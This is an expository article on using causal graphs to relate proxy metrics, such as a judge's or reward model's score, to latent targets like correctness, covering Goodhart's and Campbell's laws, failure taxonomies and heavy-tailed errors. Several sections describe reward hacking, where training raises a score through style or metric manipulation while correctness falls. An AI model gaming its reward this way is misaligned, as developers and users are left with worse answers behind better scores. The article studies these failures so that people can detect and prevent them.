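# Causal graphs linking a proxy metric to a latent target in AI evaluation and reward design

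## What proxies, latent targets and causal graphs are

In AI evaluation and training, a proxy is a quantity that developers measure in place of the outcome they care about, called the target, which they usually cannot observe. Researchers in medicine and online experimentation call the proxy a surrogate. A causal graph is a diagram of which variables influence which. Developers can use one to work out whether an action that raises the proxy will also raise the target.

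Suppose an assistant answers questions and writes code, and its developers want the answers to be correct. A judge reads each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. The judge may be a paid rater, a second language model with grading instructions, or a reward model, which is a model trained on people's preferences between answers. The judge's score is a proxy for the target, correctness. Correctness is a latent variable, which means that people don't observe it directly but infer it from its effects (the code runs) or its causes (the question was easy).

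Developers can sometimes measure correctness directly, as with arithmetic problems that have an answer key. But a code patch can pass every test in the repository and still break something for a customer a month later, and medical advice needs a specialist to check it. Training also requires judging a very large number of answers quickly, and many of the questions have no answer key. So developers settle for a cheap judge that is right most of the time.

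The team can use the judge's score for monitoring, selection or training. In monitoring, the team might have the judge score a few hundred live answers each week and investigate if the average drops, but nobody changes the assistant in order to move the score. In selection, the team uses the score to choose among existing candidates. For example, it might release the version with the highest average out of six, or have one version write sixteen answers and send the user the one that scores highest. Selection doesn't change the candidates, so whatever made an answer correct or earned it a high score was there before the scores were used. In training, the team uses the score to adjust the assistant's parameters toward whatever scores higher, which causes the assistant to produce new answers.

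In practice, one use turns into another. A weekly average that a team only meant to watch becomes a basis for selection once a manager uses it to choose between two prompts. After enough rounds of changing prompts and choosing between them this way, the team is more or less training on the average by hand.

### Causal graphs

The method goes back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) places his 1921 work at the start of the field. A causal graph consists of variables, which are quantities that can take different values, and arrows between them. For the assistant, let D be the difficulty of a question, T whether the answer is correct (1) or not (0), L the answer's length and P the judge's score. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second, so changing the first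 can change the second by a route that does not pass through any other variable in the graph. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. The graph must also have no loops, meaning that following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself, so it is usually called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

One possible graph for the assistant has four arrows. Hard questions get fewer correct answers (D → T) and longer answers (D → L). Correct answers score higher (T → P), and so do long ones (L → P). Leaving out an arrow is also a causal claim. This graph has no arrow from L to T, which means that padding an answer does not make it more correct. Under the encyclopedia's convention, the graph also implies that no hidden variable affects any two of the four variables. An author who suspects that one does draws a double-headed arrow between the two variables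 it affects.

Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one for each variable that has causes in the graph. Each gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and of whatever else moves it. With invented numbers, the equation for the score might be

P = 3 + 4T + 0.5L + U

where L counts hundreds of words and U covers every other influence on the judge and averages zero. A correct answer of 200 words then gets 8 on average. An incorrect answer of 1,000 words also gets 8. The equation has a direction that ordinary algebra lacks: causes stand on the right, their effect on the left. One can rearrange it to solve for T, but the rearranged line is no longer a claim about how correctness comes about. The graph also holds less information than the equations. It records that T and L matter to P, and leaves out how much, and even whether they raise it or lower it.

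In this graph, difficulty is a common cause of correctness and length, so the two are correlated even though neither affects the other. Statisticians also call such a variable a confounder. When questions vary in difficulty, longer answers will be wrong more often, but this pattern disappears among questions of equal difficulty. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate confounding with a job-training programme: people with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol.

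A mediator is a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. Suppose the judge runs the assistant's code against a set of tests and scores it only on the results. The path is then T → R → P, where correctness (T) affects the score (P) only through the test results (R). Two programs with the same test results get the same score on average, even if one of them is wrong.

The score is a collider, a variable with two causes. Two independent causes become correlated when someone selects on their common effect. Suppose half of all answers are correct and half are well polished, independently, and the judge passes any answer that is correct, polished or both. The four combinations are equally common, and three of them pass. Among the answers that pass, every unpolished one is correct, but only half of the polished ones are. Polish carried no information about correctness in the full set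 of answers, but among those that pass, a polished answer is less likely to be correct. This correlation comes entirely from discarding the answers that were neither correct nor polished.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Air pressure affects both a barometer's needle and the weather, so a falling needle predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not make rain more likely. The prediction uses Pr(rain | reading = low), where Pr is probability. This is the share of rainy days among days with a low reading. The effect of pushing the needle depends on Pr(rain | do(reading = low)), the share of days that would bring rain if somebody forced the reading down every day, which equals the ordinary rate of rain. The tutorial *ML beyond Curve Fitting* makes the same point with an espresso machine, whose gauge predicts the pressure in the boiler, although moving the needle does not change that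 pressure. The espresso example is closer to the assistant's case because the quantity of interest is a cause of the reading, as correctness is a cause of the judge's score.

The word "do" stands for an intervention. To intervene on a variable is to set it by some process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. In the equations, one strikes out the line for that variable and writes in the chosen value. In the graph, one deletes every arrow that points into it, an operation that Gutmann (2025) calls graph surgery. The probabilities change to match. Before the intervention, the chance of any combination of values for the assistant is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

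Pr(D) × Pr(T | D) × Pr(L | D) × Pr(P | T, L)

The intervention do(P = 9) removes the last factor and sets P to 9 in every case. The other three factors stay the same, so the share of correct answers does not change. Typing 9 into every row of a spreadsheet of scores is exactly this intervention.

Randomised trials aim to make interventions in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a drug trial in which a coin flip decides who takes the medicine. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes it, but the coin flip removes their influence.

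Seeing a variable's value and setting it sometimes support the same prediction. If the speed of an air pump determines the pressure in a room, and nothing else disturbs that relation, a person who has recorded speeds and pressures for a week can predict the pressure after turning the dial. Whether the two predictions agree depends on the arrows in the causal graph, and can't be determined from the recorded numbers alone. Selection differs from both seeing and setting. A family that picks its picnic days by the barometer gets better weather than one that picks at random, because it is choosing among days whose weather the atmosphere has already determined.

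Training the assistant on its score is an intervention, but it rarely sets the score directly, as do(P = 9) would. Developers act on the assistant, and the score rises because of something further up the graph. Under a condition that Wang and colleagues call consistency, an effect is well defined only if the treatment comes in a single version. Their standard example of a treatment that fails this condition is obesity as a cause of heart disease. "Raise the judge's score by one point" fails in much the same way. In the invented equation, getting another 25 answers in every hundred right would raise the average score by one point and improve the target. Adding 200 words to every answer would raise the score by the same amount without changing the target.

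### Correlation, and validating a proxy with it

Two events are correlated, in the encyclopedia's broad sense, when the chance of both happening differs from the product of their separate chances, so that learning about one shifts the odds of the other. Researchers usually report something narrower, the correlation coefficient:

r = cov(T, P) / (sd(T) × sd(P))

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two variables depart from their averages together, and sd is each variable's standard deviation. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relation follows a straight line. A strongly curved relation can give an r of zero, so a low coefficient does not prove that two variables are independent.

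To validate the judge this way, a team draws perhaps 500 answers, pays experts to decide whether each is correct, and checks how closely the judge's scores follow the experts' verdicts. These verdicts are called oracle labels, which are expensive judgements that the team treats as the target's true value on a small sample. Some teams count how often the judge and the experts prefer the same one of two answers. Others average over many answers and compare whole systems. This can make the same judge look much better because averaging removes much of the noise in single scores.

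All of these estimate a seeing quantity, such as Pr(T = 1 | P = p), the share of correct answers among those that score p. This is the right quantity for monitoring, as long as next month's questions and answers resemble the sample. It is not enough for training. If the 500 answers came from an assistant that nobody had yet pushed toward higher scores, the sample doesn't show how that push would affect correctness.

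### How a reward model is trained and used

In the usual recipe, developers collect a large set of prompts, have a language model write two or more answers to each, and ask raters which answer they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to assign every answer a number r such that the differences between numbers predict the raters' choices:

Pr(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

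Equal rewards predict an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the next stage, the assistant, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's answers drift away from those of the model it started as. Raters need not take part in this second stage. Unless the developers add a separate check, such as tests for code, correctness affects the reward only to the extent that raters noticed it and the reward model learned to reflect what they noticed.

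### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's law

The suspicion that an indicator may become unreliable once it is used for control predates these AI systems. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for measures of the money supply, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls this in a first-person account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.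 The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by Marilyn Strathern. Her "target" is the number people aim at, which is the proxy.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, argues that the regularities in Goodhart's remark can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Steele therefore rejects reading the remark as a warning about statistical flukes. Goodhart similarly explains that people under a new control mechanism have a reason to change their behaviour, and that authorities who have announced a number have a reason to make sure it looks achieved.

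The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same view from studying social programmes, and according to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, he did so first and independently. Campbell's law is that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* when describing the last of their four kinds of failure. It goes further than Goodhart's line because it predicts damage to the target as well as to the measurement. In one of Campbell's cases, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test and turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still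 thought that, under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, achievement tests may well be valuable indicators of what pupils have learned.

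## Theory: why one correlation can come from different causal graphs

Causal graphs make Campbell's point about achievement tests precise. Several different graphs can produce the same correlation between a score and a target, and the effect of acting on the score depends on which graph is correct.

### Three graphs, one correlation of 0.8

We now treat correctness in the example of the assistant and its judge as a matter of degree, so T can take any value. We rescale T and the score P to each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that both are normally distributed, that all effects are linear, and that the correlation between T and P is 0.8. At least three graphs would produce these numbers.

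The proxy may be a cause of the target (P → T). A team that cannot grade answers might count the relevant documents the assistant found before it started writing, and better documents do tend to produce better answers. The structural equation is then

T = 0.8P + 0.6U

where U stands for everything else that affects correctness. It is a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of P. The coefficient 0.6 keeps the standard deviation of T at 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

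The arrow may also run the other way (T → P). A judge reads the answer and gives it credit for what is right in it, so

P = 0.8T + 0.6U

Or neither affects the other, and both depend on a common cause C. If the cases are model versions instead of single answers, C could be a version's general ability, P its result on a public mathematics benchmark and T the quality of its legal advice:

T = 0.894C + 0.447U

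P = 0.894C + 0.447V

with C, U and V independent. The correlation is 0.894 × 0.894, which is 0.8 again.

When two variables are jointly normal, their averages, standard deviations and correlation determine the whole joint distribution. So the three graphs produce the same distribution, and a million labelled cases wouldn't help us tell them apart any better than 500 would.

Among cases where P happens to be 2, the target averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, whichever graph is true. In the common-cause graph, the average ability in these cases is about 1.79, which gives the same average target. Setting P to 2 in every case instead means deleting the arrows into P and keeping the other equations. If P causes T, the average target rises to 1.6. If T causes P, or C causes both, the average stays at 0 because P does not appear in the equation for T.

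| Graph | Average T among cases with P = 2 | Average T after do(P = 2) | Average P after do(T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → T | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| T → P | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| T ← C → P | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The judge's score is an effect of the target, so it goes up when the developers make the answers better, and they can use it to measure their success. But raising the score directly does not improve the answers. Raising the document count does, but the count is a poor measure of the target because it doesn't reflect changes that come from other causes. It stays the same if someone improves the answers by fixing the assistant's arithmetic, or if an update ruins the arithmetic.

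In graph terminology, the document count is a parent of the target, the judge's score is a child, and the mathematics benchmark is a sibling. A proxy can also correlate with the target without any causal connection. Over the last two centuries, the number of pirates has fallen while the planet's temperature has risen, and anyone who searches enough variables will find a few such pairs. A sibling or child can remain a useful proxy for years as long as no other cause starts to affect it. A benchmark becomes a worse proxy when its questions leak into the training data, because the result then also depends on memory of the questions, which has nothing to do with legal advice.

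A graph can also combine a common cause with a direct effect. Let C raise P by 0.9 and T by 1.11 per unit, let P lower T by 0.2 per unit, and choose the noise so that both standard deviations remain 1. The correlation is still 0.8 (0.9 × 1.11 − 0.2), and cases with P = 2 still average 1.6 on the target. But setting P to 2 lowers the target to −0.4 on average. With a strong enough hidden common cause, the effect of P on T could be any number, positive or negative, and the correlation would still be 0.8.

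### Selecting on a score and acting on it

The correlation of 0.8 is enough to predict the average effect of selection. Suppose the assistant writes sixteen answers that vary independently, as those in the validation sample did, and the team sends the user the one with the highest score. That answer will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on the score and 1.41 above it on the target. This holds whether the score is an effect of correctness, a cause of it, or shares a common cause with it, because choosing an answer doesn't change the process that produced the answers.

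Selection is no longer this harmless when each round starts from the previous round's winners, as in evolution, which Manheim and Garrabrant count as a kind of selection pressure. If a team repeatedly writes variations on its best prompt and selects among them, then after a few rounds the original 0.8 describes a population of prompts that the team is no longer selecting from.

### A score made of correctness and style

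Developers who train on a score act on something upstream of it, so the graph needs more than one route into the score. Let the judge add up two things, correctness T and style S:

P = T + S

Suppose that correctness and style vary independently across answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.75. The score then has a standard deviation of 1.25 (the square root of 1 + 0.5625), and its correlation with correctness is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Under selection, this behaves like the earlier examples. An answer with a score of 2.5, two standard deviations above average, has an expected correctness of 1.6, and good style accounts for the remaining 0.9. On average, correctness accounts for 64% of any excess in the score.

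Next the developers train the assistant, which raises the style of every answer by 2 and lowers its correctness by 0.5. The average score rises by 1.5. Someone who extrapolated from the validation sample would expect correctness to rise by 0.64 × 1.5, or about 0.96, but it has fallen by 0.5. Medical statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox.

Revalidating the judge in the usual way would not expose the problem. Adding a constant to every answer's style and subtracting another from its correctness leaves the spread of both unchanged, so the correlation between score and correctness among the new assistant's answers is still 0.8. Even if the team pooled equal numbers of old and new answers, the correlation would be about 0.54, which is lower but still clearly positive. Yet at any given score, the new assistant's answers are on average 1.46 less correct than the old one's. The team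 could detect the problem by using the experts' labels to compare average correctness before and after training, but computing only a correlation for each version discards that information.

The example assumes that better style reduces correctness, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that there is no Goodhart effect without some fairly substantive assumptions, and recommends looking for them in a causal graph. Its example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that managers judged by the number of nails, and that turned out huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the nails' number, size and strength. If steel and labour were unlimited, a factory could make more nails and keep them just as good. With a fixed supply of steel, making more nails means making them smaller. An assistant's answers have similar limits.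 Words used for a warm opening can't be used to check a step, and a confident tone leaves less room for the caveat that would have made the answer right.

### How much of a trained gain is real

Even if style takes nothing from correctness, training can spend most of its effort in the wrong place. Suppose that raising correctness by t and style by s has a cost that grows with the square of each, and that correctness costs nine times as much as style. Training maximises the gain in score minus the cost:

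t + s − (9t² + s²) / 2

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 1 − 9t = 0 and 1 − s = 0, so t = 1/9 and s = 1. The score rises by 10/9, and only a tenth of that increase comes from correctness.

With the same judge and the same correlation, the share under selection was 64%. That share depends on how much correctness and style vary among existing answers. The one-tenth share under training depends on how hard each of them is to change through training, which the validation sample doesn't measure. The two shares would be equal only if style were about 1.8 times as hard to change as correctness (the ratio of the two variances), but a pleasant tone is probably easier to learn than medicine.

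*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a project for a Stanford course on alignment, expresses this as the angle between the gradient of the proxy and the gradient of the goal. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the system's parameters raises it fastest. At 0 degrees, training on the proxy is as good as training on the goal. Below 90 degrees, the goal still improves if the steps are small enough, and above 90 it gets worse. In the example with the ninefold difference in effort, the angle is about 72 degrees when steps are measured in units of effort. If the side effect is included again, so that each point of style takes a quarter of a point from correctness, the angle becomes about 103 degrees. The best plan for the score then raises the score by 0.67 and lowers correctness by 0.08.

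In the project's own toy experiment, the angle changed during training. A small neural network learned from ten data points that came from a noisy straight-line relation. The proxy was the fit to those ten points, and the goal was the fit to fresh ones. Both improved for the first ten passes through the data. After that, the angle exceeded 90 degrees, and fitting the ten points more closely made predictions on new data worse. With the side effect of style, by contrast, the angle exceeds 90 degrees from the first step. A team therefore cannot always rely on a safe early period, and in the style case stopping training sooner would reduce the harm to the goal but not prevent it.

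### What makes a failure causal

Most later classifications of failures under Goodhart's law start from Scott Garrabrant's list of four kinds. In regressional failure, selecting for a high score also selects for upward error, as with the answer that scored 2.5 but deserved 1.6. In extremal failure, the score reaches values at which its earlier relation to the target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims, such as the contractors in Texarkana. The fourth kind, causal failure, is the contested one.

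Garrabrant originally wrote that causal Goodhart occurs when the correlation between proxy and goal is "non-causal", so intervening on the proxy may not affect the goal (quoted in Mateusz Bagiński's post on Justin Shovelain's ideas). The do(P = 2) column of the table shows this case. Manheim and Garrabrant later defined a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, and called it causal when an action by the regulator, their term for the person in charge, causes the collapse.

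They distinguish three such actions by the variable the regulator acts on. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills acts on a shared cause of their results on two tests, and the results will probably be less correlated afterwards. A regulator can also act on an intermediary by setting a variable on the path from the goal to the metric. For the judge that scores code only on its test results, this would mean setting those results so that they no longer depend on the code. A teacher who changes the grades acts on the metric. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton assigns to this last category a toy problem in which an agent can alter a variable that would otherwise predict its reward.

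The two definitions of causal Goodhart are easy to confuse. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), for example, credits Manheim and Garrabrant with the taxonomy but gives the older wording for the causal kind. Each definition can count a case that the other excludes. Suppose a laboratory raises the general ability of every model version to C = 2. By the equations above, the benchmark result and the quality of legal advice both rise to an average of 1.79. The correlation between them drops to zero, because C no longer varies and only independent noise is left. By the later definition this is a causal Goodhart effect, although the target has improved a great deal. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the overall outcome need not be worse, but argue that further work guided by the metric will bring less improvement. When training added style, correctness fell while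 the correlation within each version stayed at 0.8, so a reader who takes "collapse of the statistical relationship" to mean a lower correlation would find no Goodhart effect.

The older question, whether the action affects the target and in which direction, seems more useful to someone deciding whether to train on a score. The later definition matters afterwards, when the team wants to know whether it can keep using the score as a measure.

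The labels also depend on who counts as an actor. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, style is an ignored additional cause of the score. If the team only selects, ignoring style just increases the regressional error. If the team rewards an agent for a high score and the agent discovers that it can get one by increasing style, Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect. They classify it as an adversarial failure, although the mechanism they describe, metric manipulation, is causal. So a failure of ordinary reinforcement learning on a judge's score can be labeled causal or adversarial without any change to the graph, depending on whether one regards the assistant as a tool of the developers or as a party with an interest in the reward.

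*A Model of Goodhart's Law* tries to remove this overlap by no longer counting "adversarial" as a mechanism, because an adversary can exploit any of the others. It keeps regressional and extremal failure as faults in the design of the proxy. It splits causal failure into tampering, where the agent changes the causal structure, and generalisation, where the surroundings change for outside reasons. This separation is sensible, but the formal criteria don't quite match it. The project characterises extremal failure by an angle above 90 degrees over some stretch of training, but the style example meets that condition even at ordinary scores, because of an arrow from style to correctness.

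In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi identify three structures in which a model that learns without taking causal structure into account can end up with a proxy out of line with the true goal: an ordinary confounder, a cascading structure adapted from earlier work, and a new one, which they call "mirror confounding". Each contains a goal, a proxy, the variables from which the model learns and, where needed, hidden variables. Including the model's inputs is useful because the simple graphs of T and P omit them.

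### Whether every failure is a mistake about causes

Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal Goodhart can occur without uncertainty or a wrong understanding of the relationships. They imagine a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one place will slow the wind and invalidate the measurements. But later in the same paper they attribute causal effects to mistaken or missing understanding, or simple lack of foresight. In a companion post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim writes that causal Goodhart is "always a mistake of understanding".

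These statements are consistent because the relation between the map and the power output can change without a loss. Even a planner who understands wakes perfectly slows the wind by building windmills, so the old relation changes though nobody has made a mistake. But that planner spaces the windmills to allow for the wakes, and only a planner who forgets about them ends up with a worse wind farm than was possible.

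Bagiński and Shovelain claim that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding the causal relationships between the intervention, the target and the measurement. In their causal diagram, each variable has a function of its parents and a random component, so one can make three kinds of error. Structural errors concern the variables and arrows, such as overlooking that style affects the score. One can also have the right arrows but the wrong function, for example by assuming that each extra worked example helps as much as the last. The third error is misjudging the distribution of the random components. Each kind of error can arise in three ways: someone learned the relationship wrongly, the world changed before the intervention, or the intervention itself changed the relationship. In their view, Garrabrant's causal kind is a structural error, the extremal kind is an error of function,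 and in the adversarial kind the environment has changed by the time one acts.

This claim is hardest to defend when the proxy differs from the target only by noise. Suppose the correctness of 100 candidates is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds a purely random error with a standard deviation of 0.75. A team that knows all of this picks the candidate with the highest score, which will be about 3.1 on average. That candidate's correctness will average 2.0, while the most correct of the 100 will average 2.5. The team loses half a standard deviation of correctness even though it made no mistake about causes, and understanding the graph better would not recover the loss. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

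Bagiński and Shovelain's reply depends on their definition of a Goodhart failure, which occurs when the change in the target falls short of expectations and, on learning this, one sees that one should have intervened differently. A team that knows the size of the error expects 2.0 and gets 2.0 on average. It also had no better choice, so nothing failed by this definition. Bagiński and Shovelain also redraw what Garrabrant calls noise as a direct connection from the intervention to the measure. This fits selection reasonably well, because picking a candidate means picking its error along with its correctness.

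The reply works, but it makes the claim close to true by definition. "Should have intervened differently" has to be judged by what the team could know beforehand. If it were judged with hindsight, every unlucky pick would be a failure without a causal error, and the claim would be false. Without hindsight, someone who knows every relevant fact about the graph, including how the noise behaves, and has unlimited computing power will choose the action with the best expected result, and the definition doesn't count the remaining losses.

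Classifying errors is still useful because a misjudged noise term sometimes changes what one should do. Suppose one candidate scores 2.5 with the judge just described and another scores 2.2 with a panel whose error has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The expected correctness is 1.6 for the first and about 2.07 for the second, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score. A team that treats all scores alike will choose the first. A team that knew the errors could avoid this mistake. Bagiński and Shovelain point out that if the misjudged noise merely adds to the target and does not depend on the action, the best action stays the same and the mistake is mild.

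Researchers also disagree about how well anyone can work out the causal graph beforehand. Garrabrant had suggested inferring the causal structure by statistical methods and checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. Manheim doubts in the companion post that this is feasible. He argues that even randomised trials do not settle how causes interact unless one tests every combination of them, and that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. When a commenter asked in what sense it was NP-hard, he cited a paper and conceded that computational complexity was not his area. His point about combinations also applies to a judge's score. If tone affects the score only in long answers, varying tone in short ones will miss the effect. A team can test every combination of three or four features, but each further feature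 at least doubles the number of combinations.

### Errors with heavy tails

Other researchers study how large the error can get without specifying a causal graph. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as the goal plus an error, and for most of their results they assume that the error is independent of the goal. They keep only the top fraction of cases by the measure, then shrink that fraction. Because this is selection, the results hold for any graph that produces the same joint distribution.

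When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, selecting cases with high proxy scores causes few problems. As selection gets stricter, the correlation among the selected cases shrinks slowly toward zero, but their average on the goal keeps rising. In the example with correctness and style, the correlation within the top 1% of scores is about 0.38, and those answers still average 2.1 on correctness. A normally distributed error gives no protection against an action that raises the error directly, and training lowered the target in this same example.

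The result is different when errors are heavy-tailed. Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than x falls only as some power of x, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. An error that exceeds x typically does so by an amount proportional to x. Suppose the goal cannot go above 1, and cases are selected only if they score above a very high threshold on the measure. To pass, a case needs an error larger than the gap between its goal value and the threshold. Worse cases have a larger gap, so those that pass typically exceed the threshold by more, and the highest scores tend to belong to the worst of the selected cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among top cases turns negative here, and they call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. As selection tightens, the average value of the goal first rises and then drops back to what random choice would give.

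They derive a rough rule from this that, for heavy-tailed errors, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. Even a correlation of 0.99 would justify selecting no more tightly than the top 14%. If the error's tails are heaviest at the worst values of the goal, tighter selection can lower the goal's average without limit, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal.

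In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, the goal and the measure have a correlation of 0.8. A toy recommender moves its suggestions up or down according to a user's replies, and the user's tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The goal and the measure use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, except that the measure underestimates this drift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang sampled 100,000 sizes for the recommender's steps. The step size with the highest score on the measure, about 61,100, scored 986 on the goal, although more than 56,500 was achievable. In Bagiński and Shovelain's terms, this is an error of function, because the measure includes the arrow from past content to present taste but gets its strength wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice.

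*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses a similar model and gives much the same advice, that one can go "full speed ahead" when the error is light-tailed but should not optimise too hard when it is heavy-tailed. In a review of that post, one reader made the main objection to both models, which is that goal and error are unlikely to be independent, because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains.

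Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent and study two cases. In the first, which they call benign, goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then rises without limit as selection tightens, although its correlation with the measure among top cases goes to zero. In the second, large errors occur with low values of the goal, and the goal falls to its minimum as selection tightens. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the advice to worry more about heavy-tailed error does not hold for every kind of dependence.

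In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the theorems to argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so there should be a principled limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. They also think the strong form is plausibly the default. The mathematics supports their first point better than the second. A correlation on ordinary cases does not show how the error behaves in the far tail, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that the correlation among top cases approaches 1 when the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error. Which tail is heavier for a particular reward model is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring such tails in real applications as future work.

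## Theory of measurement: how a latent target produces a score

The equation P = T + S, in which a judge adds up correctness and style, is a small measurement model, meaning a description of which causes produce a score and how they combine. Psychologists developed much of the theory of such models because they can't directly observe intelligence or anxiety, just as AI developers can't directly observe helpfulness.

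### Reflective and formative models

In a reflective model, the latent variable causes its indicators, which are the observed quantities that researchers use to measure it. Suppose a team runs many language models on three benchmarks, in algebra, geometry and probability, and assumes that a single mathematical ability F lies behind all the results:

algebra = 0.9F + e₁

geometry = 0.8F + e₂

probability = 0.7F + e₃

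F and the three results each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Psychologists call the coefficients loadings. Each e covers whatever affects only one benchmark, including luck. The three e terms are independent of F and of each other, so F is the only common cause of the three results and the only reason they correlate.

In a formative model, the indicators make up the variable. A laboratory might define a safety index as

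index = 0.5 × refusal of dangerous requests + 0.3 × resistance to jailbreaks + 0.2 × protection of private data

where jailbreaks are prompts that people write to get around a model's restrictions. The components need not correlate. A model that protects private data well and is easy to jailbreak has a perfectly well-defined index. One can draw arrows from the components to the index, but these arrows stand for arithmetic and not for a process in the world.

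The two kinds of model have different implications when developers train on one indicator. Suppose they train on algebra problems until the algebra result rises by 0.9. If the training raised only e₁, perhaps because the AI model memorised common question types, F and the geometry and probability results stay the same. If it raised F by 1, geometry rises by 0.8 and probability by 0.7. The training may also have raised both e₁ and F. A rise of 0.4 in geometry and 0.35 in probability would fit a rise of 0.5 in F, which accounts for 0.45 of the algebra gain and leaves the other 0.45 to e₁. This calculation assumes that the training did not affect e₂ or e₃. If geometry and probability questions had also leaked into the training data, memorisation would look like ability.

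Raising the refusal component by 1 raises the safety index by 0.5, even if nothing else about the model changes. The index is nothing more than its components, so it makes no sense to object that it rose without safety "really" improving. A critic can still object to the weights, or to a team that meets its goal for the index by working on whichever component is easiest to improve. A critic can also doubt that a component measures what it should. If a model refuses the test's dangerous requests only because it has learned to recognise them, the refusal rate is a poor measure of what it would refuse elsewhere. This is again a question about a reflective model.

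People easily confuse the two. The average of the algebra, geometry and probability results is a composite, whatever produced those results. So is the output of principal components analysis, a common technique that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. Calculating these sums from the scores gives no reason to think that the sums cause the scores.

### When a score measures its target

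The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with tests that lack an adequate standard of comparison. They called a postulated attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, a construct. They proposed judging a test by its place in a nomological network, an interlocking set of laws that connect constructs to each other and to observable things.

In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety proneness or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which counts against ambition. If the current theory of anxiety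 can account for the whole pattern, including the negligible correlations, psychologists can be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety proneness.

The network can include the effects of interventions as well as passive correlations. Cronbach and Meehl thought that retesting people after an experimental intervention, such as coaching, was more powerful than retesting them after uncontrolled events. If coaching improves both pupils' schoolwork and their test scores, the test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If scores rise because coaching improves test-taking but not schoolwork, the test has poor validity. An AI developer could run the same check by training a model on a benchmark and measuring whether it also improves at the tasks customers bring.

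Cronbach and Meehl largely admitted the weaknesses of the network. When two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, that result alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in either test or in the idea of the construct. People who mean different things by a construct also can't share a validation. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one and refute the other. Two laboratories have the same problem if they disagree about whether a helpful assistant should challenge a user's plan. In practice, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed the advice to quantify construct validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

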